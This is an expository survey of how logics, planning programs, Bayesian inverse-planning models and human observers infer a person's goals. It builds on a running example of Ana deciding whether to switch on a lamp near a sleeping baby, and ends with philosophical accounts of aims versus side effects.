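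A desire can mislead without contradicting any belief. Someone wants decaf coffee and can have it only if the café has some, so the logic yields the conclusion that it does. If Ana's case includes the belief that the torch gives light only if its batteries work, the program will infer that the batteries work, because she wants light and wants the baby to sleep.

Thomason's remedy combines the logic with planning. The program first uses the defaults to find a consistent set of goals, then proposes a sequence of actions, and then checks whether the goals follow from the agent's beliefs and those actions alone. If Ana believes that the torch works, using it passes this test. If she has no idea whether it works, no plan is sure to give her both light and a sleeping baby, so every plan for this pair of goals fails the test, including the sensible plan of trying the torch to see. Thomason mentions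 that the system could be extended with trial and error and with actions that gather information.

Even with planning, the logic doesn't choose between desires that really conflict. Once wet, the hiker would like to change into dry clothes, but he would also like to avoid the two extra hours of walking it would take to go home for them. In some extensions he walks home and changes, and in others he hikes on wet. Thomason thinks the logic should only make such choices apparent. Numerical utilities can sometimes settle them, but he doubts they would help the hiker much, because utilities work best when similar decisions recur and there are suitable scales for measuring what is at stake.

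One could instead rank the defaults themselves. Following the philosopher John Horty, Wassel and Thomason do this for an agent's motives in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*. If Ana's wish to let the baby sleep has priority over her wish for light, the only extension left is the one in which she doesn't touch the switch. But Wassel and Thomason suspect that a single ordering is too simple to combine emotional strength, the value of outcomes and risk.

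They also describe a dieter who is equally tempted to eat a slice of cheesecake and to keep to the diet. The logic gives one extension with the cheesecake and one with the diet, but none in which the dieter compromises on a low-calorie dessert, because no default recommends that dessert. Similarly, Ana might open the curtains a little, which would let in some light from the street and perhaps make the baby stir, but an observer who relied on the extensions wouldn't expect her to.

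Some compromises fit better into a system with ranked alternatives. *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Alice, whose preferences for Saturday are, in order, to visit John, visit her parents or watch a film. If she believes that John is away, she intends to visit her parents. Ana's list might be the lamp, then the torch, then searching by touch. If a rule against using the lamp near a sleeping baby had priority over this list, she would move on to the torch. This works only for compromises already on the list, but Governatori and colleagues prove that the time needed to compute an agent's goals and intentions grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

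### The cost of assuming that nothing interferes

Hobbs and Gordon assume weighted abduction, in which a program incurs a penalty for taking the "et cetera" condition of their subgoal rule for granted and prefers the conclusions whose assumptions carry the lowest penalties. They don't say how to set the penalties, so the following numbers are invented.

Suppose the program assigns a penalty of 2 to assuming that nothing interferes with the switch, and 3 to assuming that nothing interferes with the torch, because Ana might not think of the torch. It then ranks the switch first. If information about the baby raises the penalty for the switch to 10, it ranks the torch first. A designer could also include a rule that the condition that nothing interferes fails whenever an act would harm something the agent cares about more than her end. Once the program had the information that the baby's sleep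 mattered more to Ana than light, the assumption about the switch would contradict its other information, so the program couldn't make that assumption whatever the penalty.

The costs can be set to negative logarithms of probabilities, so that adding costs multiplies the probabilities. With the 20 independent goals from the earlier example, the assumption that none of them stops Ana costs −ln(0.98²⁰) ≈ 0.40. If the observer rules out ten of the goals, the cost falls to about 0.20. In a chain of three subgoals, each with its own "et cetera" condition costing 0.40, the total is 1.20, which corresponds to a probability of about 30%. That is probably too low, because the same few goals are likely to threaten all three steps, and the program would count them three times.

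### New facts and new wants

In *Defeasible normative reasoning* (Spohn, 2019), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn distinguishes two ways a practical conclusion can change. He separates purely normative obligations, which hold whatever the facts are, from fact-regarding obligations, which take the agent's beliefs into account. He compares this to the difference between what is valuable in itself and what is valuable for what it leads to.

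Spohn, in *Raesonieren mit bedingten Normen*, uses the same distinction to resolve a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. By the norms alone, he ought to go and to tell them, but given the fact that he won't go, he ought not to tell them.

Spohn represents beliefs with a ranking function, which gives each possible course of events a number for how firmly the agent disbelieves it, with 0 for no disbelief. A second function ranks the same courses of events by how badly they violate her norms. Fact-regarding obligations come from the sum of the two. Spohn writes about obligations, but one can apply the method to Ana's wants by letting the second function measure how much she would mind each outcome. With invented numbers:

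| What happens | Disbelief | How much Ana minds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| She flips the switch and the baby wakes | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| She flips the switch and the baby sleeps on | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| She leaves the switch alone and stays in the dark | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rank of an act is the lowest sum among the ways it could turn out. Flipping the switch has rank 2 and staying in the dark has rank 1, so she should stay in the dark. Before the baby came into it, flipping the switch would have had rank 0, and she should have flipped it. (The torch also has rank 0 if she doesn't mind using it.)

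Two different discoveries would restore the original conclusion. If Ana learns that the baby sleeps through anything, the disbelief numbers in the first two rows swap, and flipping the switch has rank 0 again. If instead the baby is due for a feed and she no longer minds waking it, the 3 in the first row becomes 0, while the disbelief numbers stay the same. An observer who keeps the two columns separate can tell which one to revise when he learns something new.

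The rank of flipping the switch can never exceed 2, because Ana disbelieves only to degree 2 that the baby will sleep on. So if she minded the dark to degree 3, choosing acts by these sums would, oddly, have her flip the switch even if she expected to wake the baby and minded doing so to degree 100. Spohn (2025), in *Rank-based decision theory and conditional deontic logic*, himself describes the extension of ranking theory to decisions as lacking, and proposes a modified version of the one earlier attempt.

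### Goals that nobody has entered

The four systems bring in the baby at different points:

| System | Where the extraneous goal enters | What settles the conflict | Conclusion before the goal is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench-Capon and Prakken's arguments | As a premise of an argument against the act | An ordering of values | Ana wants to flip the switch, or either the switch or the torch will do |
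| Thomason's defaults | As another desire default | The agent's choice between extensions | A single extension, in which she flips the switch |
| Weighted abduction | As a reason to doubt the "et cetera" condition | The cost of the assumptions | She has the goal of flipping the switch, assuming that nothing interferes |
| Spohn's rankings | In the ranking of what she minds | The sum of the two rankings | Flipping the switch ranks better than staying in the dark |

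In all four systems, someone has to give the program the fact that Ana wants the baby to sleep, or a rule from which it follows. Until then, the program reasons as if she doesn't care whether the baby wakes. Only weighted abduction records that the conclusion depends on nothing else interfering, and the cost it assigns to that assumption doesn't indicate what might interfere.

Sometimes a program has information about Ana's goal but hasn't yet connected it with the switch. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR* describes a working program that can withdraw a conclusion because it has reasoned further, without new information. It might have the facts that Ana wants the baby to sleep, that the cot is by the lamp and that bright light wakes babies, but still conclude that she will flip the switch until it puts them together. In a language as rich as first-order logic, no program can produce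 all and only the conclusions that would survive every possible argument. An agent that has to act can't wait for the reasoning to finish, so it has to rely on what it has concluded so far. But more reasoning won't help if Ana's goal doesn't follow from the program's information.

Thomason acknowledges that, outside small examples, an agent's relevant wishes are too numerous to enter by hand. Default logic also has no way to infer new defaults, and he notes that many desires seem to be felt rather than inferred.

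Wassel and Thomason make some progress by adding rules that derive one desire from another. A traveller who wants to brush his teeth at bedtime needs toothpaste, so a general rule gives him the desire to have some. When he finds he forgot to pack any and later passes a chemist's, he can form the goal of buying some. A designer could add similar rules for the desires that usually come with having a baby in the house, but these would have the same limits as ViewGen's stereotypes.

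### When the observer runs the program

Bench-Capon and Prakken, Thomason, and Spohn write mainly about how an agent decides what to do. Hobbs and Gordon intend their rules for inferring other people's goals as well, and Carberry (1990) uses default inference to recognise another agent's plan. An observer can also use the other systems, but must be careful about what he enters.

The causal rules should express Ana's beliefs, so if she has forgotten that the baby is in the room, the observer has to leave that fact out. The value ordering also has to be hers. Bench-Capon and Prakken let it vary with the agent and the context, so he can't simply reuse the ordering she had last week, when she wasn't late.

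As with the identical torches, Ana can pick either extension, but the observer needs evidence about which one she will pick. Thomason similarly warns against choosing by preference when *beliefs* conflict, because the more attractive plan may rest on a false assumption. Without evidence about Ana's choice, the observer can still predict that she won't both turn on the lamp and keep the baby asleep.

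## From an observed action back to an end

Suppose the observer knows nothing about the keys or the baby and sees Ana flip the switch. To work out why, he has to choose among all the purposes a lit lamp could serve, whereas when he reasoned from her end to a means, he only had to choose among the few ways she knew of getting light. She might want to find her keys, read a letter, test the bulb or show a neighbour that she is home, and any of these would fully explain the act.

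Looking more closely at an action may not reveal the goal behind it. In *Goal Ascription for the A-rational*, Clarke gives the example of Bob, who reaches into a tin and grasps some biscuits. The movement of his hand doesn't settle whether he wanted the biscuits, wanted whatever was in the tin, or grasped them by accident.

The observer can narrow down the actor's possible goals by assuming that she is fairly rational and would have acted differently if she had wanted something else. His conclusion then depends on what else she could have done and on whether he has thought of everything she might want.

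### Simulation only runs forwards

One way to understand Ana is to imagine being her. Pratt (1990), in *Psychological Simulation and Beyond*, describes a chess player who wants to know whether his opponent will notice a threat. He imagines seeing the board from the other side, without knowing his own plan, and finds out how easily he spots the threat. He needs no theory of how people think, because he uses his own mind as a model of his opponent's.

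But this model only runs forwards in time. Imagining a state of mind shows the player what it would lead to, whereas explaining an action requires finding what led to it. In another of Pratt's examples, someone asks a colleague to take coffee to an office where, as the colleague knows, a meeting has just ended. The colleague works out that the person asking wants the people at the meeting to have coffee and wrongly thinks they are still there. He can't work this out by imagining that he has decided to ask for coffee and seeing what happens next.

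Simulation is still useful for testing an explanation, but only after someone has thought of it. The colleague can imagine wanting to give the people coffee and see whether he would then make the request. The observer can imagine wanting to read a letter and see whether he would flip the switch.

Pratt illustrates where such ideas might come from with a room that has a heavy chest and some very high shelves. If you consider dragging the chest under the shelves, you will soon think of using it to reach them. If someone else asks you to put the chest there and you wonder why, you will think of the same use. Pratt proposes that people use one mental index for both tasks, which leads from a condition to the goals it would help achieve. He offers this as a hypothesis for psychologists to test.

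The index can't be too strict. The chest should suggest reaching the shelves even if one would also need to put a stool on top of it, and the request for coffee makes sense only if the man who made it had a false belief. But if the observer could attribute whatever false beliefs he liked, he could explain any act by any goal.

An index like this would help the observer when Ana flips the switch, since he only has to ask what light is good for. It would help less when she leaves the switch alone for the baby's sake, because he would have to ask what darkness is good for, and people seldom ask that about a room that was already dark.

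### Ruling out destinations

*A preference-based interpretation of other agents' actions* (Lang, 2004) turns the assumption of rationality into an exact method. The observer assumes that the actor is following a best plan for her goal and keeps only the goals for which her actions so far could be the start of such a plan. For simplicity, Lang also assumes that the actor doesn't care whether anyone is watching.

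His example is a graph with nine nodes, which we can think of as road junctions. A is connected to B, C, D and F. C is also connected to D and E. G is connected to D, E and I, and H is connected to F and I. Ana starts at A, knows the map, and wants to reach a single junction by a shortest route.

She walks to D. The observer can rule out B, C and F, because each is one move from A and she would have gone straight there. He can rule out E because the shortest route to it goes through C, and H because the shortest route goes through F. This leaves D, G and I. (I is three moves from A, whether she goes through D and G or through F and H.) If she then walks on to G, only G and I are left.

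With this method, the observer never reconsiders a goal he has ruled out, even as the agent takes further steps. That is reasonable as long as he was right to rule it out.

### The dog at C

Now suppose Ana wants to get to E but also wants to avoid a dog at C. Her best route is A, D, G, E. The observer doesn't know about the dog. The table applies Lang's definitions to her walk, first on the assumption that she takes shortest routes and then on two looser assumptions.

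| Ana's moves so far | She takes a shortest route | She takes no useless steps | Only her latest move has to make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | D, G, I | D, E, G, H, I | D, G, I |
| Then to G | G, I | E, G, H, I | E, G, H, I |
| Then to E | None | E | C, E |

An observer who assumes shortest routes rules out her real destination at her first step. After her second step, he is sure that she is going to G or I. After her third, no possible goal is left. Lang takes an empty list of possible goals to mean that the actor is less rational than the observer assumed. In a similar case, the observer knows that the actor wants to reach G but sees him walk to B, a dead end. Lang's observer then concludes that the actor is not rational.

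But Ana looks irrational only because the observer's list doesn't include what she is trying to do. In Lang's model a goal is a set of places where the actor would be content to finish, so it can't include avoiding somewhere on the way. Allowing her several acceptable destinations doesn't help, because if E is one of them, she could have reached one in at most two moves, and she took three.

The second assumption is that Ana takes no useless steps, which means that she couldn't leave out some of her moves and still get there. Going to E through D and G passes this test, although it isn't the shortest route. Lang offers several readings of this assumption. The actor may be only moderately good at planning, or some moves may have costs that the observer doesn't know. The second reading fits the dog. (Lang's own list for the first move also includes F, apparently by mistake, since she could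 have left out everything except the last step to F.)

With this assumption the observer correctly identifies E at the end. But after her first move he has five candidates instead of three, and he still can't tell why she went the long way round. If she set out for E again tomorrow, he wouldn't know which route she would take.

The third assumption lets the observer ignore the earlier part of Ana's walk and ask only whether her latest move was sensible from where she stood. He can then recover from having ruled out E. But he must now also consider C, the one junction Ana is trying to avoid, because someone at G could reach it through E.

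Even an observer who suspects another goal can't identify it from this walk. Ana might be avoiding the dog, or she might have a letter to post at G. E is connected only to C and G, so anyone who reaches it without passing through C has to go through G. The observer could learn more by watching her set out for E from C. If she is avoiding the dog, she will go straight to E, but if she has a letter to post, she will go through G.

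Ana may also have gone through D because she didn't know there was a road from C to E. Lang extends his method to actors with incomplete knowledge. In one of his examples, an actor checks whether the second of two lamps is on, finds that it is, and flips the switch of the first. If she believed at the start that the first lamp was on, she is turning it off. If she believed that exactly one lamp was on, she has now worked out that the first is off, so she is turning it on. Lang's table lists six starting beliefs that would make sense of these two acts, and 15 combinations of belief and goal.

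### How probable is each goal?

Lang's method either keeps a goal or drops it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give each goal a probability instead. They call their approach inverse planning because it starts from a model of how people plan and works backwards, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

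The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer saw anything. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of the actions if she had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the posterior, the probability of the goal given what she did, the observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

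Suppose Tom is asleep on the sofa, a torch is within Ana's reach, and she flips the lamp switch. The observer thinks she wants either to find her keys or to wake Tom. With invented numbers, he gives finding the keys a prior of 0.9 and waking Tom a prior of 0.1. Someone looking for her keys would probably have used the torch, so the likelihood of flipping the switch is only 0.3. Someone who wanted to wake Tom would very probably have used the lamp, so that likelihood is 0.9. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.27 and 0.09, which normalize to posteriors of 0.75 and 0.25.

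The torch affects the result even though Ana never touched it. If there had been no torch, the likelihood for the keys might have been 0.95, and their posterior would have been about 0.90.

Then the observer remembers that Ana bought a new bulb this morning and might be testing it. He gives this explanation a prior of 0.1, which he subtracts from the prior for the keys, and a likelihood of 0.95.

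| Goal | Likelihood | Prior without the bulb | Posterior without the bulb | Prior with the bulb | Posterior with the bulb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find her keys | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Wake Tom | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Test the bulb | 0.95 | – | – | 0.1 | 0.22 |

The observer has seen nothing new, but his confidence that Ana is looking for her keys has dropped from 75% to 56%. His earlier arithmetic was correct. But posteriors always add up to 1, so the goals he had thought of shared out the probability that belonged to the bulb. A goal that isn't on the list in effect has a prior of zero, and nothing Ana does can raise it. (He also hasn't considered that she might be looking for her keys and expect Tom to wake without wanting him to.)

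The same approach can deal with the dog. Baker and colleagues assume that actors usually, but not always, choose the best action. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where value is the negative of the expected cost of reaching the goal that way. The higher β is, the more reliably the actor chooses the best action. Suppose each move costs 1 and β is 2. If Ana only wants to get to E, she has about a 5% chance of walking A, D, G, E. If she also will not go through C, the chance is about 91%.

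Say the observer knows she is going to E and gives the wish to avoid C a prior of only 5%. The posterior is about 48% after one such walk and about 94% after a second. So he can discover an unlikely extra goal fairly quickly, as long as he has considered it.

If he hasn't considered it, he will conclude that Ana wanted to get to E and took an odd route. This is better than ending up with no goal. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) argues that when actors depart from the assumed model, probabilistic inference can get gradually worse where a strict test fails. But the observer may not notice that anything is wrong. Lang at least learns from his empty list that one of his assumptions is false. The Bayesian observer gets a similar warning only if he looks at the 5% before dividing by the total.

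### What infants expect

Well before they can talk, infants seem to assume that actions are efficient. In 1995 the psychologists György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues showed twelve-month-olds a small circle that repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Then they removed the barrier. In one test the small circle jumped as before, and in the other it moved straight to the large circle, which the infants had not seen it do. The infants looked longer at the jump, which psychologists take as a sign that the infants had not expected it. A second group, who had first seen the circle jump when the barrier was not in its path, showed no such difference.

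The infants seem to have expected the circle to reach the same goal in the most direct way available. If they had only learned how it moves, the straight path should have surprised them more. Baker and colleagues report that in this and later studies, infants aged six to twelve months could infer any one of the environment, the action and the goal from information about the other two. For example, a jump towards the large circle is evidence that something is in the way.

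Gergely and Csibra call this way of interpreting behaviour the teleological stance. Clarke explains that the infant only has to relate the action, the state it leads to and the physical obstacles, without thinking about beliefs or desires. This resembles Lang's simplest case, in which the actor knows the whole map. The stance can't account for someone who wrongly thinks there is a barrier, or for a dog that only Ana minds.

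In *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) found that their model could account qualitatively for several inferences that infants make before they can talk. This doesn't show that infants compute probabilities. Liu and Spelke (2016) write that by the age of five, children attribute beliefs and desires by assuming that people plan to get the most reward at the least cost. They add that questions about the origins of this ability remain open.

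Clarke doubts that all such judgements involve reasoning, because some are too fast. In one study he cites, three-month-olds adjusted their posture within about 100 milliseconds of a caretaker starting to reach down to pick them up. By one estimate, even identifying a speech sound takes 125 to 167 milliseconds. He tentatively concludes that people recognise some goals through processes that are more like perception than reasoning, and that their other knowledge hardly affects these processes. He admits that the infants might be responding to a kind of movement rather than to its goal.

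If Clarke is right, learning about the baby may not change the observer's first impression when he sees Ana's hand move towards the switch. He may have to correct that impression by thinking about it, as people do with optical illusions.

### Comparing inverse planning with people's judgements

To test whether adults' judgements fit inverse planning, Baker and colleagues showed people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told participants that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched 99 of these animations. Each animation paused before the dot arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

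The gap had the same kind of effect as Ana's torch. If the wall was solid, a dot that went around it could be heading for either the upper or the lower corner on the far side. If the wall had a gap offering a shortcut to the lower corner and the dot still went around, participants thought the lower corner was less likely to be the goal.

Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. One assumes a single fixed goal, one allows the goal to change, and one allows a subgoal on the way to the final goal. The fourth is a simple rule that uses only the dot's latest move, much like the last column of the table about Ana's walk. A second experiment showed 16 participants a longer path and asked what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 participants saw up to four paths to a single marked goal and judged which of two routes the dot would take from a new starting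 point. The table gives the correlations between each model and people's judgements.

| Model | Judging the goal during the walk | Judging an earlier goal afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

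The simple rule does almost as well as the best model, so the high correlations in the first column do little to distinguish them. The main evidence against the rule comes from trials in which the dot's latest moves could have led to either corner. When the dot had earlier gone around a wall with a gap, participants rated the upper corner nearly twice as likely as the lower one, whereas the rule predicted about equal ratings. People therefore remember and use the earlier part of a path.

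The third experiment is closest to the case of the dog. Some of the paths started from different points but made a detour through the same unmarked spot. People inferred that the dot wanted to go there and expected it to do so again. The model with one fixed goal always predicted the direct route, so it failed to predict the detours. The model with changing goals could explain a detour as a change of goal, but then it predicted more changes. All these models use Bayes' rule and differ mainly in the kinds of goal they allow.

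Allowing more kinds of goal also makes it easier to infer goals the agent doesn't have. As Baker and colleagues point out, infinitely many goals could explain any behaviour, and adding subgoals can always make a path fit better. If someone strays a little from the direct route home from work, she may have no other goal. If she goes a few blocks out of her way to the same place every day, she is probably stopping for something. The evidence is even stronger if she also passes that place on her way home from the doctor's. Their method gives complicated goals lower priors, so it infers a subgoal only when the detours are large or frequent enough to outweigh the lower prior.

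Whether a route counts as a detour also depends on the agent. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger, in *Beyond rationality*, found that people quickly learn an agent's habitual movements and discount them when working out its goal. When participants explained superfluous movements in their own words, whether they mentioned a goal depended on the path's efficiency for that agent, not its objective efficiency. So an observer who knows that Ana always dawdles should infer less from her taking the longer route to E.

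These experiments are a better test of how people choose between possible goals than of how they come up with them. Participants knew they were watching an intelligent being with a goal, and in the first two experiments all the possible goals were marked on the screen.

### Plans that fail

An actor's plan can also fail because she planned badly. An observer who considers only the goals her actions would achieve will then rule out her actual goal. People can avoid this mistake from an early age. Eighteen-month-olds will help an adult they have seen try to do something and fail.

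In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) developed a program that makes such inferences. One of their test cases is a maze with locked doors, three gems, and single-use keys. An agent that wants the blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, when it should have collected two other keys first. The agent can no longer reach the blue gem, but the program still infers that the agent wanted it.

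The program does this by assuming that agents plan only a limited number of steps ahead, act on that plan, and then plan again. It simulates many such planners with different goals and gives more weight to those whose actions match what it observes. This is the kind of test by simulation that Pratt described, and it also needs candidate goals to test.

In a pilot study, eight people judged an agent's goal at several points along ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. The program's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with their average judgements, compared with only 0.51 for an alternative method that treats departures from the best route as random slips. When the agent turned back to fetch a second key in one case, people switched to the blue gem, but the alternative method still favoured the yellow one because it treated turning back as a fairly likely slip. Eight people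 are too few for a firm conclusion, but the program also did reasonably well on moves that five people made themselves. Three-quarters of the way through, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a task with five.

Another possible explanation for Ana's walk is that she didn't look far enough ahead to see that going through C was shorter. If so, she will probably take the shorter route once someone points it out, whereas someone who is afraid of the dog won't.

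### When the goal is not on the list

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their program considered only finite sets of goals, whereas the set of goals people might pursue is easily infinite. Much research on inferring goals still has this limitation. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines the problem in the usual way, as finding the actor's true goal in a finite set of candidates that includes it, so a program never faces the case in which Ana wants something that isn't on its list. *GRAIL* (2026), which learns from demonstrations how actors behave when they have each goal, also assumes a closed, known set. It lists this as a limitation and leaves methods for detecting new goals and adding them to the set for future work.

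Some researchers have dropped the fixed list of possible goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which people watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word being spelled. Their model proposes words from the letters stacked so far, based on which letters tend to occur together. It then checks whether someone spelling each proposed word would have stacked the blocks this way. The model was about as accurate as exact Bayesian inference over hundreds of words, with a fraction of the computation, and it predicted people's guesses better.

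It also reproduced some of their mistakes. Misleading letters can prompt wrong proposals, and even careful checking can't find the right word until it has been proposed. This supports Pratt's view that producing explanations and testing them are separate tasks, though the evidence concerns words, not motives. Someone guessing a word knows that the answer is a word, while the observer doesn't know whether Ana's reason involves keys, neighbours or a dog.

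An observer who can talk to the actor can also infer goals from what the actor says. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps someone cook without a fixed list of dishes. The person says she wants a quick Italian dinner and boils some water. The robot uses a language model to propose dishes that fit what she has said and done, and fetches pasta. When she adds the pasta to the pot, several dishes are still possible, so the robot asks whether she wants red or white sauce. Ghose and colleagues report that, in simulated cooking tasks and a small real-world trial, this method made fewer mistakes than methods that used only words or only actions.

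The robot asks a question when its uncertainty about the goal exceeds a threshold that accounts for the disruption of interrupting. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities it assigns to the goals, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The threshold is c × log n, where n is the number of goals it is considering and c is high just after a question and then falls.

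In the example of Ana and the switch, when the observer has thought only of the keys and of Tom, his probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is about 0.56 (using natural logarithms). If c is 0.85, the threshold is about 0.59, so under this rule he wouldn't ask. Once he has thought of the bulb, the entropy is about 0.99 and the threshold about 0.93, so he would ask. An observer who has overlooked a goal can therefore be too confident to ask the question that would reveal it.

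A question also helps only if it is about the goal that explains the action. The robot considers dishes as possible goals, and it asks about ingredients, appliances and what kind of food the person likes. Suppose she chops the tomatoes by hand because a blender would wake the baby. The robot may conclude that she wants a chunky sauce, and asking whether she prefers red or white sauce won't correct this unless she mentions the baby.

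## Telling an aim from a side effect

Most actions have results that the actor isn't aiming for. In Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), a man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler to his presence. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man turned on the light intentionally, because he wanted light and believed that the switch would provide it. He had no wish to alert a prowler, so he didn't do that intentionally.

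An observer can deal with this case by finding out what the man knew. Similarly, if Ana has forgotten that the cot is in the room, she isn't trying to wake the baby when she flips the switch. But suppose she remembers the baby, decides she is running too late to care, and flips the switch anyway, knowing that she will wake it. She might instead have flipped it *in order to* wake the baby for a feed. From the doorway, the two acts could look exactly alike.

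### Knowing that it will happen

A person can know that an act will have a result without intending that result. Someone who has a tooth filled, for example, may know that it will hurt but not intend to be in pain. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, discuss the problem such cases raise for logicians. Many logics of knowledge and belief assume that people know or believe whatever follows from what they know or believe. If we assume the same about intention, everyone who intends to have a tooth filled also intends to be in pain.

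Weakening the assumption a little doesn't help. Suppose the baby will wake tonight if and only if Ana flips the switch. Then "Ana flips the switch" and "the baby wakes" are true in exactly the same possible situations, and a logic that represents an intention only by the situations in which it succeeds can't distinguish intending one from intending the other. Khaitovich and Özgün argue that we need finer distinctions. In one of their examples, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. He agrees to the treatment intending to save his teeth with a 50% chance, but he doesn't intend to lose them with a 50% chance.

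They explain this by saying that people can intend only what they believe they control. The patient controls whether his risk falls to 50%, but not the risk that remains. Control doesn't explain Ana's case, because she controls whether the baby wakes as much as whether the lamp goes on. The two results differ because her plan depends on the light being on but not on the baby being awake.

### The two bombers

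Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, looks for the difference between an aim and a side effect in what an intention leads the actor to do next. He compares two pilots who both want to help win a war by weakening the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing this will also kill the children. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces the example to Anscombe's remarks on terror bombing and to similar cases by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Philosophers mostly use the example to ask whether it is worse to kill people as a means than as a side effect, but Bratman is mainly interested in the pilots' psychology.

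On his account, an effect that an actor intends has three marks:

- She looks for ways to secure it. Terror Bomber has to work out when the school will be full and which bombs to use. Strategic Bomber has no such problem to solve.
- She adjusts if it looks like failing. If the children move to another building, Terror Bomber changes his target, while Strategic Bomber flies on to the plant.
- She rules out plans that conflict with it. Suppose a troop movement elsewhere would help the war effort but would also prompt the enemy to evacuate the children. Strategic Bomber can order it, but Terror Bomber can't without giving up his plan.

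If Ana wants to wake the baby for its feed, she will tilt the lampshade towards the cot, and stroke the baby's cheek if it stays asleep. She certainly won't pull up the hood of the cot first. If she only wants to find her keys, she may well pull up the hood, and she will be glad if the baby sleeps on.

An observer can see these marks only when the effect is uncertain. If the baby wakes the moment the lamp comes on, Ana has nothing to adjust, whether waking the baby was her aim or a side effect. The observer also has to know more about the actor than Bratman's story provides. In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci criticizes the moral principle, but his argument that the story includes too little about the pilots' minds and circumstances also applies here. Someone who sees only two planes from the ground doesn't have the names Bratman uses to tell readers which pilot is which.

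### What it is to try

Hobbs and Gordon define trying by what causes the act. Slightly simplified, and in the notation used earlier, an agent *a* tries to bring about e₁ if there is an act e₂ such that:

goal(a, e₁) ∧ subgoal(e₂, e₁, a) ∧ cause(subgoal(e₂, e₁, a), do(a, e₂))

That is, she has the goal e₁, she has e₂ as a subgoal of it, and she does e₂ *because* it is a subgoal of e₁. This excludes Pat's drive to the shop where Chris happens to be. Even if Pat planned to look for Chris there one day, today's drive wouldn't count if Pat went only because the milk had run out.

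By this definition, when Ana flips the switch to find her keys, she is trying to get light. She isn't trying to wake the baby, even if she is sure it will wake.

A person can try for something and get it without having succeeded. Hobbs and Gordon imagine a student who studies for the final, scores zero, and passes the course because the professor gives everyone an A as a political protest. They say this student has "lucked out". An observer who knew only that the student wanted to pass, studied and passed would wrongly credit the studying.

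The causal condition also counts some accidents as attempts. In another of Davidson's examples, a climber could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion, and the thought of doing so upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. If he had already adopted letting go as a subgoal, the subgoal caused him to let go, so by the formula he was trying to save himself. In their prose, Hobbs and Gordon require the act to be a *direct* result of the subgoal, which seems right, but the formula only requires the subgoal to cause the act.

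Their definition is more useful for describing what the observer wants to know than for finding it out, because he can't apply it without already knowing Ana's subgoals. The next two definitions at least suggest a question he could ask about her.

### If it were going to happen anyway

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an actor intends a result if she would have acted differently had her act made no difference to that result. Suppose Ana flips a switch to get light, and this wakes the baby. Light is her aim, because she wouldn't have flipped the switch if she were going to have light anyway. Waking the baby is a side effect, since she would still have flipped it if the baby were going to wake anyway.

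Their definition compares the act, *a*, with a reference set of alternatives, REF(a). EU is expected utility, the average value of the possible results, weighted by how likely the actor thinks they are. An actor who does *a* intends to affect a set of variables O if some set O′ that includes O meets two conditions:

- EU(a) ≤ EU(a′ with O′ fixed as it would be under a), for the best a′ in REF(a).
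- No smaller part of O′ meets that condition.

Suppose Ana values light at 5, the baby's sleep at 3, and the effort of flipping the switch at −1, and that the light will wake the baby. Flipping the switch is then worth 5 − 1 = 4, and leaving it alone is worth 3, so she flips it. The table shows what leaving the switch alone would be worth if some of the results of flipping it were going to happen anyway.

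| What will happen anyway | Value of leaving the switch alone | As good as flipping it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | No |
| The room will be light | 5 | Yes |
| The baby will wake | 0 | No |
| Both | 5 | Yes, but the light alone is enough |

So Ana intends to affect the light but not the baby's sleep, although she is certain the baby will wake and minds this. The last row shows why the definition needs its second condition, without which she would intend everything that came with the light.

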